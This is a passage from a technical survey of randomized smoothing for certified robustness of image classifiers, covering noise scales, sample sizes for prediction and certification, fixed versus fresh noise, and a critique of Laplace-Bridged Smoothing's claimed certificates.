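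The estimator that chooses σ has to be robust as well as accurate, because its certified radius limits the final one. Giving it more choices can hurt: when Sun and colleagues added 0.75 to the three candidate scales, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41% to 35% before any fine-tuning. Using only 0.25 and 0.5 did better, with 78% clean accuracy and 48% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, compared with 73% and 49% for a fixed σ = 0.5. Choosing σ per input therefore makes most sense when one system must provide some protection over a wide range of radii, since a single well-chosen σ still does better at a single target radius.

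### Where the trade-off stands

Between 2019 and the end of 2025, better base classifiers raised certified accuracy at small and medium radii. With the best fixed σ for each radius, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 49% to 64% at radius 0.5, from 37% to 52% at 1.0 and from 19% to 24% at 2.0. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 43% to 57% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 29% at 1.0, but at 1.5 the denoised classifiers certify 11%, compared with 14% for the 2019 network. Dual smoothing certifies about 9% of CIFAR-10 images against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

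A larger σ still lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 reduced clean accuracy by 13 points with the networks of 2019 and by 18 points with the much larger networks in the 2025 comparison.

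## How many noisy copies a prediction needs

The smoothed classifier depends only on the base classifier and σ, not on n. A larger n makes the defender's prediction more likely to match the smoothed classifier's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### When more votes help and when they hurt

Take two classes, and suppose that each noisy copy of an image gets the correct label with probability p, independently of the others. For odd n, the vote is right when more than half of the copies are right, which has probability

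Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k > n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. With p = 0.7 and n = 5, the terms for three, four and five correct copies are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the vote is right 84% of the time. The table gives the same calculation, in per cent, for other values.

| p | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 11 | n = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
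| 0.7 | 70 | 84 | 92 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 55 | 59 | 63 | 84 |
| 0.45 | 45 | 41 | 37 | 16 |

If a single noisy copy of an image is classified correctly with probability p, adding copies moves the majority vote's chance of being right towards 100% when p is above one half and towards 0% when p is below it. The share of correct votes among n copies has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the distance between p and one half roughly quadruples the number of copies needed. For the vote to be right 95% of the time, 15 copies are enough at p = 0.7, but about 270 are needed at p = 0.55.

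A test set usually contains images of both kinds, so accuracy over the whole set need not rise steadily with n. Suppose p is 0.7 for 80% of the images and 0.45 for the other 20%. The smoothed classifier gets exactly 80% right. The estimate from n copies gets 65% right at n = 1, 75% at n = 5, 81% at n = 11 and 83% at n = 101. It then falls back towards 80% as the majority vote becomes less likely to classify the harder images correctly by chance.

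An attack lowers p, so robust accuracy usually needs a larger n than clean accuracy. If p falls from 0.95 to 0.6, a number of copies that was ample for the clean image is no longer enough. If p falls below one half, extra copies help the attacker. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports what looks like an extreme case on CIFAR-10. An attack aimed at the most frequent label could reduce the accuracy of a defence with many noisy passes to 0%, while a defence with a single pass kept about 40% or more. However, the paper's account is brief, and the attack may have been less fully optimised against the single pass.

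With more than two classes, the correct class only needs more votes than any other single class. If it gets 45% of the copies and two other classes get 30% and 25%, more copies help. In a two-class vote with random tie-breaking, two copies are exactly as accurate as one, and four as three, so an even n wastes one copy. Ties almost never happen when the defender averages probabilities or logits instead of counting votes.

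### Close votes and abstention

PREDICT, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues, applies a binomial test to only the votes for the two leading classes. The test calculates the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly, in either direction. PREDICT returns the leading class if that probability is at most α, the permitted error probability, and otherwise abstains.

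With α = 0.001 and all votes going to two classes, the leading class needs 67 of 100 votes to pass the test, about 55.3% of 1,000 or 51.7% of 10,000. Ten copies are never enough, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 0.002 under fair coin tosses, but eleven unanimous copies just pass. Anyone who wants to predict from only a few copies has to drop the test or accept a much larger α.

PREDICT can return a class other than g(x), the smoothed classifier's answer, only if that class leads the vote and the test then passes. Cohen and colleagues use a theorem by Hung and Fithian to show that the test passes with probability at most α when a class other than g(x) leads, so PREDICT returns such a class with probability at most α. This bound does not guarantee that the returned class is the true label.

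They ran the procedure on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The entries are percentages of test images.

| n | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 23 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 68 | 28 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 69 | 30 | 1 |

(The prose of the paper's appendix gives 4% abstention at n = 10,000, but its table and main text both give 1%.)

Even at n = 100, the answers that PREDICT returned matched the top class over 100,000 copies 100% of the time, to the nearest percentage point. The smoothed classifier's own mistakes, rather than sampling error, therefore account for nearly all the incorrect answers. Using a hundred times as many copies reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, adding 4 points of correct answers and 7 points of incorrect ones. The share of returned answers that were correct fell from 74% to 70%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a defender loses little accuracy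 by stopping at 100 copies. A defender who always returned the leading class would probably recover some of those 4 points of correct answers without any extra copies.

Whether to allow abstention depends on what is being measured. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to limit what a model's answers reveal about its inputs, counts abstentions when it reports certified radii but makes the classifier always return a label when it tests attacks. Otherwise an attack could fail only because the model refused to answer, and that would count as a success for the defence. Abstention can also explain most of the difference between two defences, as in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), where a 60-point difference in abstention accounts for most of a 72-point difference in certified accuracy between two kinds of noise.

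### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Smoothing averages over several noisy copies of the input, and the random noise also makes the classifier's output harder for the attacker to predict. Either the averaging or the unpredictability could explain why attacks on smoothing fail. To separate the two, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, removed the unpredictability by resetting the random seed before every prediction, so the classifier added the same n noise vectors to every input. They then attacked both versions on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the classifier's error and pulls it back inside the perturbation limit.

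Under this attack, the robust accuracies of the two versions converged at about five copies. With more copies than that, an attacker who knew the exact noise did essentially no better than one who had to guess it. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining several predictions made close to the original image, and that the randomness of the noise adds nothing. Robust accuracy may well keep rising beyond five copies, since the convergence shows only that fixing the noise no longer made a difference.

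A likely reason for the convergence is that knowing the noise only lets the attacker overfit to it. When the noise is fixed, the attacker can calculate the exact gradient of the average error over the defender's n copies and tailor the perturbation to them, whereas fresh noise requires a perturbation that works on average over all possible draws. These tasks are very different with one copy, but as n grows, the defender's copies become a better sample of all possible draws, and tailoring the perturbation to them helps the attacker less.

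Results on diffusion-based purification support this explanation. This defence adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model over many steps and classifies the result, usually with a single noise draw. Lucas and colleagues tested DiffPure, a defence of this type, on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 88% with its usual random noise and 67% when they reused the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and alternating between three matched the random version. They stress that the fixed version kept most of the robustness, but 21 points is still a large loss.

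Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, found a much larger one. They attacked a purification defence on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and varied what the attacker knew about the noise.

| Noise known to the attacker | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27 |
| Noise added to the image at the start | 45.41 |
| Noise added during the denoising steps | 35.25 |
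| Both | 16.80 |

They conclude that this kind of defence works mainly by hiding the best direction of attack, and that it can be weak at removing adversarial perturbations. Some of the disagreement may come from what each team held fixed. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, whereas most of the loss in the 2024 experiment came after the attacker also learned the noise in the denoising steps. The models and attacks also differed.

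The two papers agree on averaging. Liu and colleagues ran a further test in which they gave the attacker 128 known sets of noise and built a small one-step perturbation from the average attack direction across them. This perturbation raised the classifier's error far less than one built for a single known set. They argue that averaging over noise may smooth the error surface that the attacker climbs, though random noise alone may not.

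An older result suggests the opposite. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) attacked several defences on 100 ImageNet images and found that the deterministic ones failed at distortions below 0.02, while the randomized ones withstood distortions up to 0.025 or 0.035, depending on the noise setting. But the deterministic defences included bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values and doesn't average over copies, so the gap could come just as easily from the averaging as from the randomness. Lucas and colleagues' comparison separates these effects better because only the seed changes.

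### What a fixed seed gives the attacker

The certificate no longer holds if the seed is fixed and the attacker knows it. The proof concerns the probability of each class under Gaussian noise, and the votes estimate those probabilities only if the noise is independent of the attacker's perturbation. An attacker who knows the n noise vectors can look for a perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel most of those n copies, even if it would still classify nearly all other noisy copies correctly.

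In principle, then, fixed-seed smoothing should be easier to attack, and Lucas and colleagues find it odd that their attack gained so little. They tested it only with PGD, and a stronger attack might gain more. They leave the effect of knowing the seed to future work.

A fixed seed also makes every answer repeatable. This helps attackers who cannot see inside the model and have to search by submitting inputs, because random answers would make it hard to tell whether a small change to the image brought them closer to success. Once they find an adversarial example, it works every time and they can share it.

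Keeping the seed secret is only a partial remedy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, accepts secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as fresh draws from a known distribution, but rejects a single fixed random vector added to a network's output. A smoothing seed falls between these cases because the defender can replace it at any time, but attackers can keep searching against the same noise until then.

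Another option is to derive the seed from the input and a secret key, so that each image always gets its own fixed noise. Attackers can still get new noise for practically the same image by changing one pixel by one intensity level. If all inputs share one seed, this change gains them almost nothing because the noise stays the same.

Fresh noise can itself be attacked through the software that generates it. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two attacks on randomized smoothing by someone who can influence the random number generator. The simpler attack substitutes a different noise distribution. The other is harder to notice because it changes only one bit in every 64 inside the generator.

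### Repeated attempts

When each prediction uses fresh noise, an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly until the model misclassifies it once. The attacker needs only the returned label, not gradients or any knowledge of the model. Lucas and colleagues call this threat the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in.

Let q be the probability that a complete prediction, made from n copies, is correct on a given input. The probability that N independent predictions are all correct is qᴺ. If the classifier gets an input right 99% of the time, the probability that it gets it right on all 100 of 100 independent tries is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With a fixed seed, every try gives the same answer.

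The comparison between the two versions holds on average over seeds. A seed drawn once at random gives the right answer on this input with probability q, and that answer never changes. Averaged over inputs and seeds, accuracy after N tries is therefore the mean of q for the fixed version and the mean of qᴺ for the random one, which can't be larger. Lucas and colleagues write the inequality for each input separately, but it can fail for a particular seed. In the example, the model gets the input wrong on every try with one seed in a hundred, whereas with fresh noise it would have a 37% chance of getting all 100 tries right.

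To measure the effect, they ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, split its predictions at random into groups of n and took a vote in each group. A single set of forward passes therefore gives an estimate of q for every image and every n. Accuracy under repeated attempts was lower with fresh noise than with a fixed seed at every n they report, including n = 100, and it kept falling as the number of attempts grew.

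More copies help greatly on images with a clear majority. If each copy is right with probability 0.7, the chance that 100 predictions in a row are all right is 0.03% with 11 copies each and 99.9% with 101. More copies help much less when the vote is close. If that probability is 0.55, a vote of 101 copies is right 84% of the time, so at least one mistake in 100 predictions is practically certain. An attacker can also perturb an image to make its vote close, then resubmit it repeatedly.

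Abstention limits errors but doesn't eliminate them. If PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability up to 0.001 on each try, the chance of at least one such answer is up to 9.5% in 100 tries and 63% in 1,000. A defender who expects N tries should therefore divide the permitted error probability by N, which requires more noisy copies or more abstentions.

The number of tries to allow for depends on the application. *DiffHammer*, a 2024 paper on attacking diffusion-based purification, argues that a single evaluation understates the risk from resubmission. It typically allows ten tries, reasoning that a login system, for example, would then block the attacker. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) object that a spam or phishing filter keeps no record of attempts, so attackers can retry indefinitely. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19% when they corrected errors in earlier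 gradient calculations and counted an attack as successful if any of several purified copies fooled the classifier.

They suggest repairing this by purifying several copies and taking a majority vote, just as smoothing goes from n = 1 to a larger n. This recovered part of the lost robustness against standard attacks, but failed against a new attack that spreads its changes smoothly over many neighbouring pixels.

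### Averaging a handful of copies

Some defences that add noise to an existing model average the network's outputs instead of counting votes. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP, which represents images and text descriptions as vectors, or features, and picks the class whose description is closest to the image. It averages the features of the noisy copies, then moves the original feature towards the average and past it.

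Averaging features in this way is closely related to averaging logits, because CLIP's logits are proportional to the dot product of the image and text features. Using the averaged feature directly would give the same top class as averaging the logits. With n noisy copies, the random error of such an average is proportional to 1/√n. It is 58% as large with three copies as with one, 38% with seven and 32% with ten, so each extra copy helps less than the one before.

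The number of copies needed also depends on the attack. Malik and colleagues generated their attacks on the undefended model and applied the defence afterwards, so the perturbations were never selected to survive noise. An adaptive attack would leave more images with a narrow margin, and the calculations above suggest that these images need more copies.

Results from ten copies or fewer can also vary a lot from run to run. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) smooths a different output, a score for whether an input comes from the kind of data the model was trained on. Under attack on a CIFAR-10 model, 5 or 10 noisy samples sometimes gave better results than larger numbers. The paper attributes this to chance, because the results became more stable as the number of samples grew. If a value of n below about ten appears to be best, the defender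 can repeat the test with new noise and check whether the difference between values of n is larger than the difference between runs.

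## How many noisy copies a certificate needs

A certificate takes far more noisy copies than a prediction. Both require finding which class leads among the copies, but the certificate's radius depends on pA, so it also requires finding how far that class leads. Cohen and colleagues found 100 copies adequate for a prediction but used 100,000 for a certificate.

### The CERTIFY procedure

The certification procedure, CERTIFY, takes an input x, a noise scale σ, a permitted error probability α and two sample sizes, n₀ and n. The usual values are n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

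1. Run the base classifier on n₀ noisy copies and note the most frequent class, c.
2. Run it on n fresh noisy copies and count how many of them, k, get class c.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the share of all possible noisy copies that get class c.
4. If p is above one half, return c and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard method from 1934. The bound is the smallest share for which the probability of getting c on k or more of the n copies is at least α. It equals the α-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution and exceeds the true share with probability at most α, whatever the value of n. A small sample therefore gives a smaller radius that is just as reliable.

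The table shows the result at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| n | Bound if 90% agree | Radius if 90% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.774 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 | 1.91 |
| unlimited | 0.900 | 0.64 | unlimited |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies adds 0.3 to the radius when all the copies agree, but only 0.02 when 90% of them agree. Most methods for reducing the number of copies use this difference.

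If the first sample picks the wrong class, CERTIFY almost always abstains, because a class without a majority of all possible noisy copies passes step 4 with probability at most α.

That argument requires two separate samples. Suppose two classes each get exactly half of all possible noisy copies, so that no positive radius is correct. If CERTIFY chooses the class from a separate sample before counting, it returns a false certificate with probability at most α. If it uses the same copies to choose the class and compute the bound, the error probability can reach 2α, because either class could happen to lead by a misleading margin. The stated guarantee is then wrong unless α is halved to cover this worst case.

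### The largest radius that n copies can prove

Suppose all n copies get class c. A classifier that returns c with probability p does this with probability pⁿ, so the Clopper–Pearson bound solves pⁿ = α. The radius is then

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With α = 0.001, the largest certifiable radius is 1.50σ for n = 100, 2.46σ for 1,000, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 3.81σ for 100,000. This limit applies even if the base classifier returns the same class everywhere and the true radius is infinite.

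The limit grows slowly because n unanimous copies only show that the other classes have a combined share below about 6.9/n, and Gaussian tails are so thin that cutting this share tenfold changes Φ⁻¹ very little. Solving the formula for n gives a minimum of 301 copies for a radius of 2σ, 5,114 for 3σ, about 218,000 for 4σ and 24 million for 5σ. With 100,000 copies, raising α tenfold increases the limit only from 3.81σ to 3.91σ.

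Certified-accuracy curves fall to zero at this limit. Many images have a pA so close to 1 that all their noisy copies get the same label, and these images all reach the limit together. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows how many there can be. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify is 1.91, so certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was zero. Allowing up to 500,000 copies per image raised the limit to 2.10 and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 to 29.8%, close to the 34.2% at radius 1.5.

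Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, points out that part of the drop comes from slack in the Clopper–Pearson bound. With 100 copies, the bound cannot exceed 0.93, so if the true share is higher, the bound is never wrong and the permitted 0.1% error probability goes unused. Voráček uses it by drawing a random number w between 0 and 1 and multiplying the observed count's own term in the tail probability by w. When all copies agree, this raises the bound from α^(1/n) to (α/w)^(1/n), provided w is above α.

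This randomized bound has an error probability of exactly α, and Voráček proves that no other valid bound more often rules out shares that are too low. But the gain is small. With 100,000 copies and w = 0.5, the limit rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. The same votes can also give different radii on different runs, and a defender who redraws w until the radius looks good loses the guarantee.

### Using fewer copies for every image

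The simplest way to reduce computation is to lower n and accept smaller radii. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured how much the radii shrink on the networks that Cohen and colleagues released. The entries are average certified radii at α = 0.001.

| Dataset and σ | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
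|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 |
| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 |
| ImageNet, 1 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 |

Using a tenth of the copies reduces the average radius by 14% to 30% here. Using a hundredth, the saving in the paper's title, reduces it by about half. The paper's summary gives a typical loss of 20% for using one or two orders of magnitude fewer copies, but that figure fits only the tenfold reduction.

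Their analysis explains the pattern. The lower bound sits about z√(pA(1 − pA)/n) below pA, where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. Putting this into the radius formula and averaging over images whose pA lies mostly near 1 gives

average radius with n copies ≈ (1 − 1.64z/√n) × average radius with unlimited copies

The factor 1.64 rises to 2 if pA is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The noise scale σ cancels out, so the relative loss should be about the same at every σ. The formula predicts a loss of 16% at n = 1,000 and 51% at n = 100, which is close to most of the measurements.

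However, an average doesn't show the loss at large radii. With 100 copies and σ = 0.5, no image can be certified beyond 0.75, however stable its votes are. Small samples therefore suit a defender with a modest target radius. If 1,000 copies prove that radius for an image, the defender needs no more. The defender can also use the formula to identify images that probably wouldn't reach the target even with unlimited copies.

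Seferis and colleagues use the same copies to pick the class and compute the bound, which is the flaw described above. Halving α to correct it lowers the limit at n = 100 from 1.50σ to 1.45σ.

### Spending copies where they add radius

Chen and colleagues give each image its own sample size. The defender sets a full budget, such as 100,000 copies, and a maximum loss of radius, such as 0.05. For each possible pA, the method calculates in advance the smallest sample size that keeps the radius within that loss of the full-budget radius. The calculation takes less than a second and doesn't depend on the network or the images.

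To certify an image, the defender first classifies 1% of the budgeted noisy copies (1,000 here) and computes a confidence interval for pA. The precomputed mapping gives a sample size for each end of the interval, and the defender uses the larger. Images with near-unanimous votes get most of the budget, while those with moderate agreement need few copies because their radius hardly depends on n.

On ImageNet at σ = 1, the input-specific method cut the average from 100,000 copies to about 26,000 and the time for 500 images from 962 minutes to 250. Giving every image 26,000 copies takes equally long but yields a smaller average radius, 0.917 instead of 0.958. It also limits every radius to 3.46, so certified accuracy at 3.5 is zero, while the input-specific method still reaches 13.4%. However, the input-specific method certifies slightly fewer images at small radii, for example 31.8% instead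 of 32.6% at radius 1.0.

How much the method saves depends on the set-up. When Lin and colleagues tested it in 2026 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it cut certification time by only a third and lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by two percentage points.

The final bound in Chen and colleagues is also statistically flawed because it reuses the 1,000 pilot copies that determined the sample size. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes a sample size chosen without looking at the votes. Discarding the pilot copies, which make up 1% of the sampling budget, would fix this.

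### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Often the defender only wants to know whether an image is certifiable at some target radius r, not the largest radius possible. If r and σ are both 0.5, for example, pA has to exceed 0.84. If only half of the first few hundred copies get the leading class, the answer is clearly no, and there is no need to run the remaining 99,000 or so.

However, the defender can't compute a Clopper–Pearson bound after every copy and stop when it passes the threshold, because each check adds to the overall chance of error. A defender who finds 100,000 copies inconclusive also can't draw more and test again at the same α, because the first test has already used up the permitted error.

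One remedy, which Horváth and colleagues used in 2022, is to plan a few stages of increasing size and divide α among them. Voráček instead uses a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each copy. With probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true share, so the defender can stop after any copy.

Voráček's simplest construction updates the interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two. At 2ᵏ copies it uses α/(k(k + 1)) of the permitted error, and these amounts sum to α. Between updates the last interval remains valid. This keeps the intervals within a constant factor of the narrowest possible ones that allow stopping at any time. After t copies their width is of the order of √((log(1/α) + log log t)/t), compared with √(log(1/α)/t) for a single interval planned in advance. The extra log log term, which grows extremely slowly, comes from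 being able to stop at any time.

In the example with a threshold of 0.84, 64 unanimous copies are enough to certify the image, or 40 if the defender had planned to stop at 40. After 1,024 unanimous copies, the sequence gives a certified radius of 2.28σ, compared with 2.47σ for a single planned test.

A second construction treats each possible value of pA as the odds in a betting game. It rules out a value if a gambler betting against it would have multiplied the starting stake by more than 1/α.

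Lin and colleagues found that, at σ = 0.5, the betting method was about eight times as fast as CERTIFY on CIFAR-10 and five times as fast on ImageNet, and certified accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points at every radius. Of the methods here that keep the ordinary guarantee, confidence sequences look like the best default when the target radius is known. They save the most when an image's pA is far from the threshold and may need very many copies when it is close.

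### Raising the vote share with an ensemble

The number of copies also depends on the classifier, since an image with a higher pA needs fewer copies to pass a given threshold. Horváth and colleagues raise pA by averaging the logits of several separately trained networks on each noisy copy.

The margin is the leading class's logit minus the runner-up's. Suppose that under noise each network's margin has mean 1 and variance 1, and that the margins of any two networks have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging m networks leaves the mean at 1 but reduces the variance to 0.5 + 0.5/m, which is 0.6 for five networks. If the margin is roughly Gaussian, averaging five networks raises pA from 0.84 to 0.90 and the largest provable radius from 1.0σ to 1.29σ.

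Each noisy copy now takes five forward passes. For a target of 0.75σ, the higher pA reduces the number of copies needed by a factor of about five, so the total computation in this example stays about the same. The main benefit is greater robustness. In Lin and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the ensemble raised certified accuracy from 41.4% to 48.4% at radius 0.5 and from 21.8% to 29.5% at radius 1.0.

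### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Two newer methods avoid most or all of the noisy forward passes by estimating their outcome. Accelerated Smoothing, from Bhardwaj and colleagues in 2024, trains a second network to predict the class counts. According to Lin and colleagues, it has no formal guarantee. Predicted counts should not certify more images than real counts do, but in their CIFAR-10 results at radius 0.5, predicted counts certify 48.1% of images and real counts certify 41.4%.

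Lin and colleagues' own method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, works as follows.

1. Run the network once on the clean input. Record the features, which are the outputs of the second-to-last layer, and the logits. Calculate how each feature changes with each pixel value.
2. Assume that the features change linearly with the noise. Gaussian noise on the pixels then produces approximately Gaussian logits, centred on the clean ones. The method also adds some variance for uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
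3. Replace the softmax of these Gaussian logits with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of class probabilities. A formula called the Laplace bridge converts the means and variances of the logits into Dirichlet parameters.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the predicted class has the highest probability, and convert the count into a radius as in CERTIFY.

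Drawing a list of ten probabilities takes almost no time compared with a forward pass. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, the method was 494 times as fast as CERTIFY with one network and 267 times as fast with another. It was about 30 times as fast on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, and 11 to 14 times as fast on a server.

It also reports much higher certified accuracy, and for networks trained without noise. The table gives the results at σ = 0.5.

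| Method and training | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CERTIFY, no noise | 8.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CERTIFY, noise | 63.4 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace-Bridged, no noise | 85.4 | 83.4 | 81.1 | 75.2 |
| ImageNet, CERTIFY, no noise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, CERTIFY, noise | 56.5 | 52.7 | 45.4 | 34.6 |
| ImageNet, Laplace-Bridged, no noise | 67.0 | 62.5 | 58.2 | 46.5 |

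Lin and colleagues present these as valid certificates and offer two justifications. The first is a Taylor expansion, which supports the linear approximation in step 2 when the noise vector is short. The second, for step 3, is a theorem that bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the softmax of the Gaussian logits and the Dirichlet distribution. The bound is proportional to the variance of the logits. They argue that the approximation is accurate when the weights are well determined or the softmax is locally flat, and that these conditions dominate in certification.

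### Why the guarantee does not survive

The first two rows for CIFAR-10 are measurements of real votes. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY's lower bound is typically within half a percentage point of the true vote share. If the correct class won a majority of noisy copies for 85.4% of the images, CERTIFY would have certified nearly all of them at radius 0. It certified 8.4%, which is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. If CERTIFY and Laplace-Bridged Smoothing were run on the same kind of network, as the described set-up indicates, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing's lower bound on pA is false for at least three quarters of the test images.

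The linear approximation is one cause. The Taylor expansion requires a short noise vector, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28. The approximation treats the classifier as linear, and a linear classifier's certified radius is its distance to the boundary. For two classes, this is m/G, where m is the clean margin and G is the length of its gradient with respect to the pixels. The margin would reach zero at this distance if it kept falling at its initial rate. In a real network it can fall faster, so m/G is a reasonable estimate of the distance to the decision boundary but not a lower bound.

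The Dirichlet distribution adds a larger error. With two classes, centred logits m/2 and −m/2, and a variance of s for each, the Laplace bridge gives the parameters (1 + eᵐ)/(4s) and (1 + e⁻ᵐ)/(4s). When s is large, both parameters are close to zero, and nearly every draw gives one class a probability close to 1. The leading class then wins a share of the draws close to

1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

As the noise grows, the vote share of a linear network falls towards one half, but the share of Dirichlet draws levels off at the network's softmax probability on the clean image.

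For example, suppose the clean margin is 4, which gives a softmax probability of 98%, and the noise gives the margin a standard deviation of 20. A linear network would return the leading class on 58% of the noisy copies, and at σ = 0.5 the radius would be 0.10. The Dirichlet draws give a share of 98% and a radius of 1.05. With more classes the formula is more complicated, but the share still levels off at a value determined by the clean logits and the relative sizes of their variances.

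This may explain why an ordinary network appears to be certifiably robust at radius 1.0 on 75% of CIFAR-10, since ordinary networks are highly confident on most clean images. It also means anyone can enlarge the certificates by rescaling the logits. Halving the softmax temperature τ doubles the margin in the example to 8 and raises the radius from 1.05 to 1.70 without changing any real votes.

The theorem doesn't rule any of this out. It compares the Dirichlet distribution with the linear approximation, not with the real network on noisy images, and it assumes that the logits vary little. Its proof also uses Dirichlet parameters that match the mean and covariance of the softmax probabilities, whereas the procedure uses the Laplace bridge formula, which generally gives different ones. Even if the divergence were small, the error it allows would have to be subtracted from pA before computing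 the radius. A divergence of 0.01 allows a probability to be wrong by up to 0.07, which alone would limit every radius to about 1.5σ. The procedure doesn't subtract this error. The Clopper–Pearson step only covers the error from drawing a finite number of lists, so more draws make the estimate more precise but don't reduce the error from the approximation.

The radius theorem also doesn't cover the classifier that the method actually runs, which predicts the class with the largest Dirichlet parameter. The theorem requires a single base classifier for x and all its neighbours, but this method builds a new linear approximation at every input. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows how a certificate can fail in the related case where σ changes with the input. In its example, the procedure assigns the point (50, 0) a radius well above 50, yet the origin,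 which lies inside that radius, belongs to a different class.

Attack results also make such a guarantee implausible. Cohen and colleagues attacked an ordinary 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found it substantially less robust than smoothed networks, the best of which certified only 43% of images at radius 0.5. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports 81% for an ordinary network of the same design.

This diagnosis also fits Lin and colleagues' finding that training with noise slightly lowers their certified accuracy, which they attribute to less concentrated logits and less well-separated classes. For real smoothing, by contrast, noise training raised accuracy from 8% to 63%. The radii from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing are not certificates, but they may still be useful for ranking images by likely robustness.

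### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi and colleagues also replace most of the noisy copies, but they explicitly state a weaker guarantee and prove it. Their proxy certificates limit the rate of false approvals, in which the proxy approves a prediction that an attacker has changed. With the default limit, at most 5% of future inputs will on average be false approvals, even if an attacker perturbs every input by up to the target radius r.

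The proxy adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the network's score for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. Choosing the threshold takes 200 to 500 unlabelled clean inputs like those expected in use.

1. Run an ordinary certificate on each calibration input at radius r, using about 2,000 noisy copies. If an input passes, no perturbation within r can change its prediction, so it can't lead to a false approval.
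2. Add noise once to each input that failed and record the network's score.
3. Set the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves these failed inputs rarely enough.

An attacker can perturb an input to raise its chance of approval, so "rarely enough" has to allow for that. The inequality behind the radius theorem limits the increase. To keep the rate under attack below 5%, the rate on clean inputs must stay below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). The table compares this limit with the results for a 50-layer network on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, with all figures given as percentages of inputs.

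| r | Ordinary certificate approves | Proxy approves | Clean limit | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8 | 72.9 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| 0.14 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 2.71 | 2.29 |
| 0.25 | 64.9 | 46.3 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 54.7 | 29.0 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 45.5 | none | 0.08 | – |

The clean limit is also why the proxy approves nothing at radius 0.75. The method adds one imaginary failure to the count to guard against unlucky calibration sets. With 500 inputs, that failure alone gives a rate of 0.2%, which is above the limit of 0.08%. Getting under the limit would take at least about 1,200 calibration inputs.

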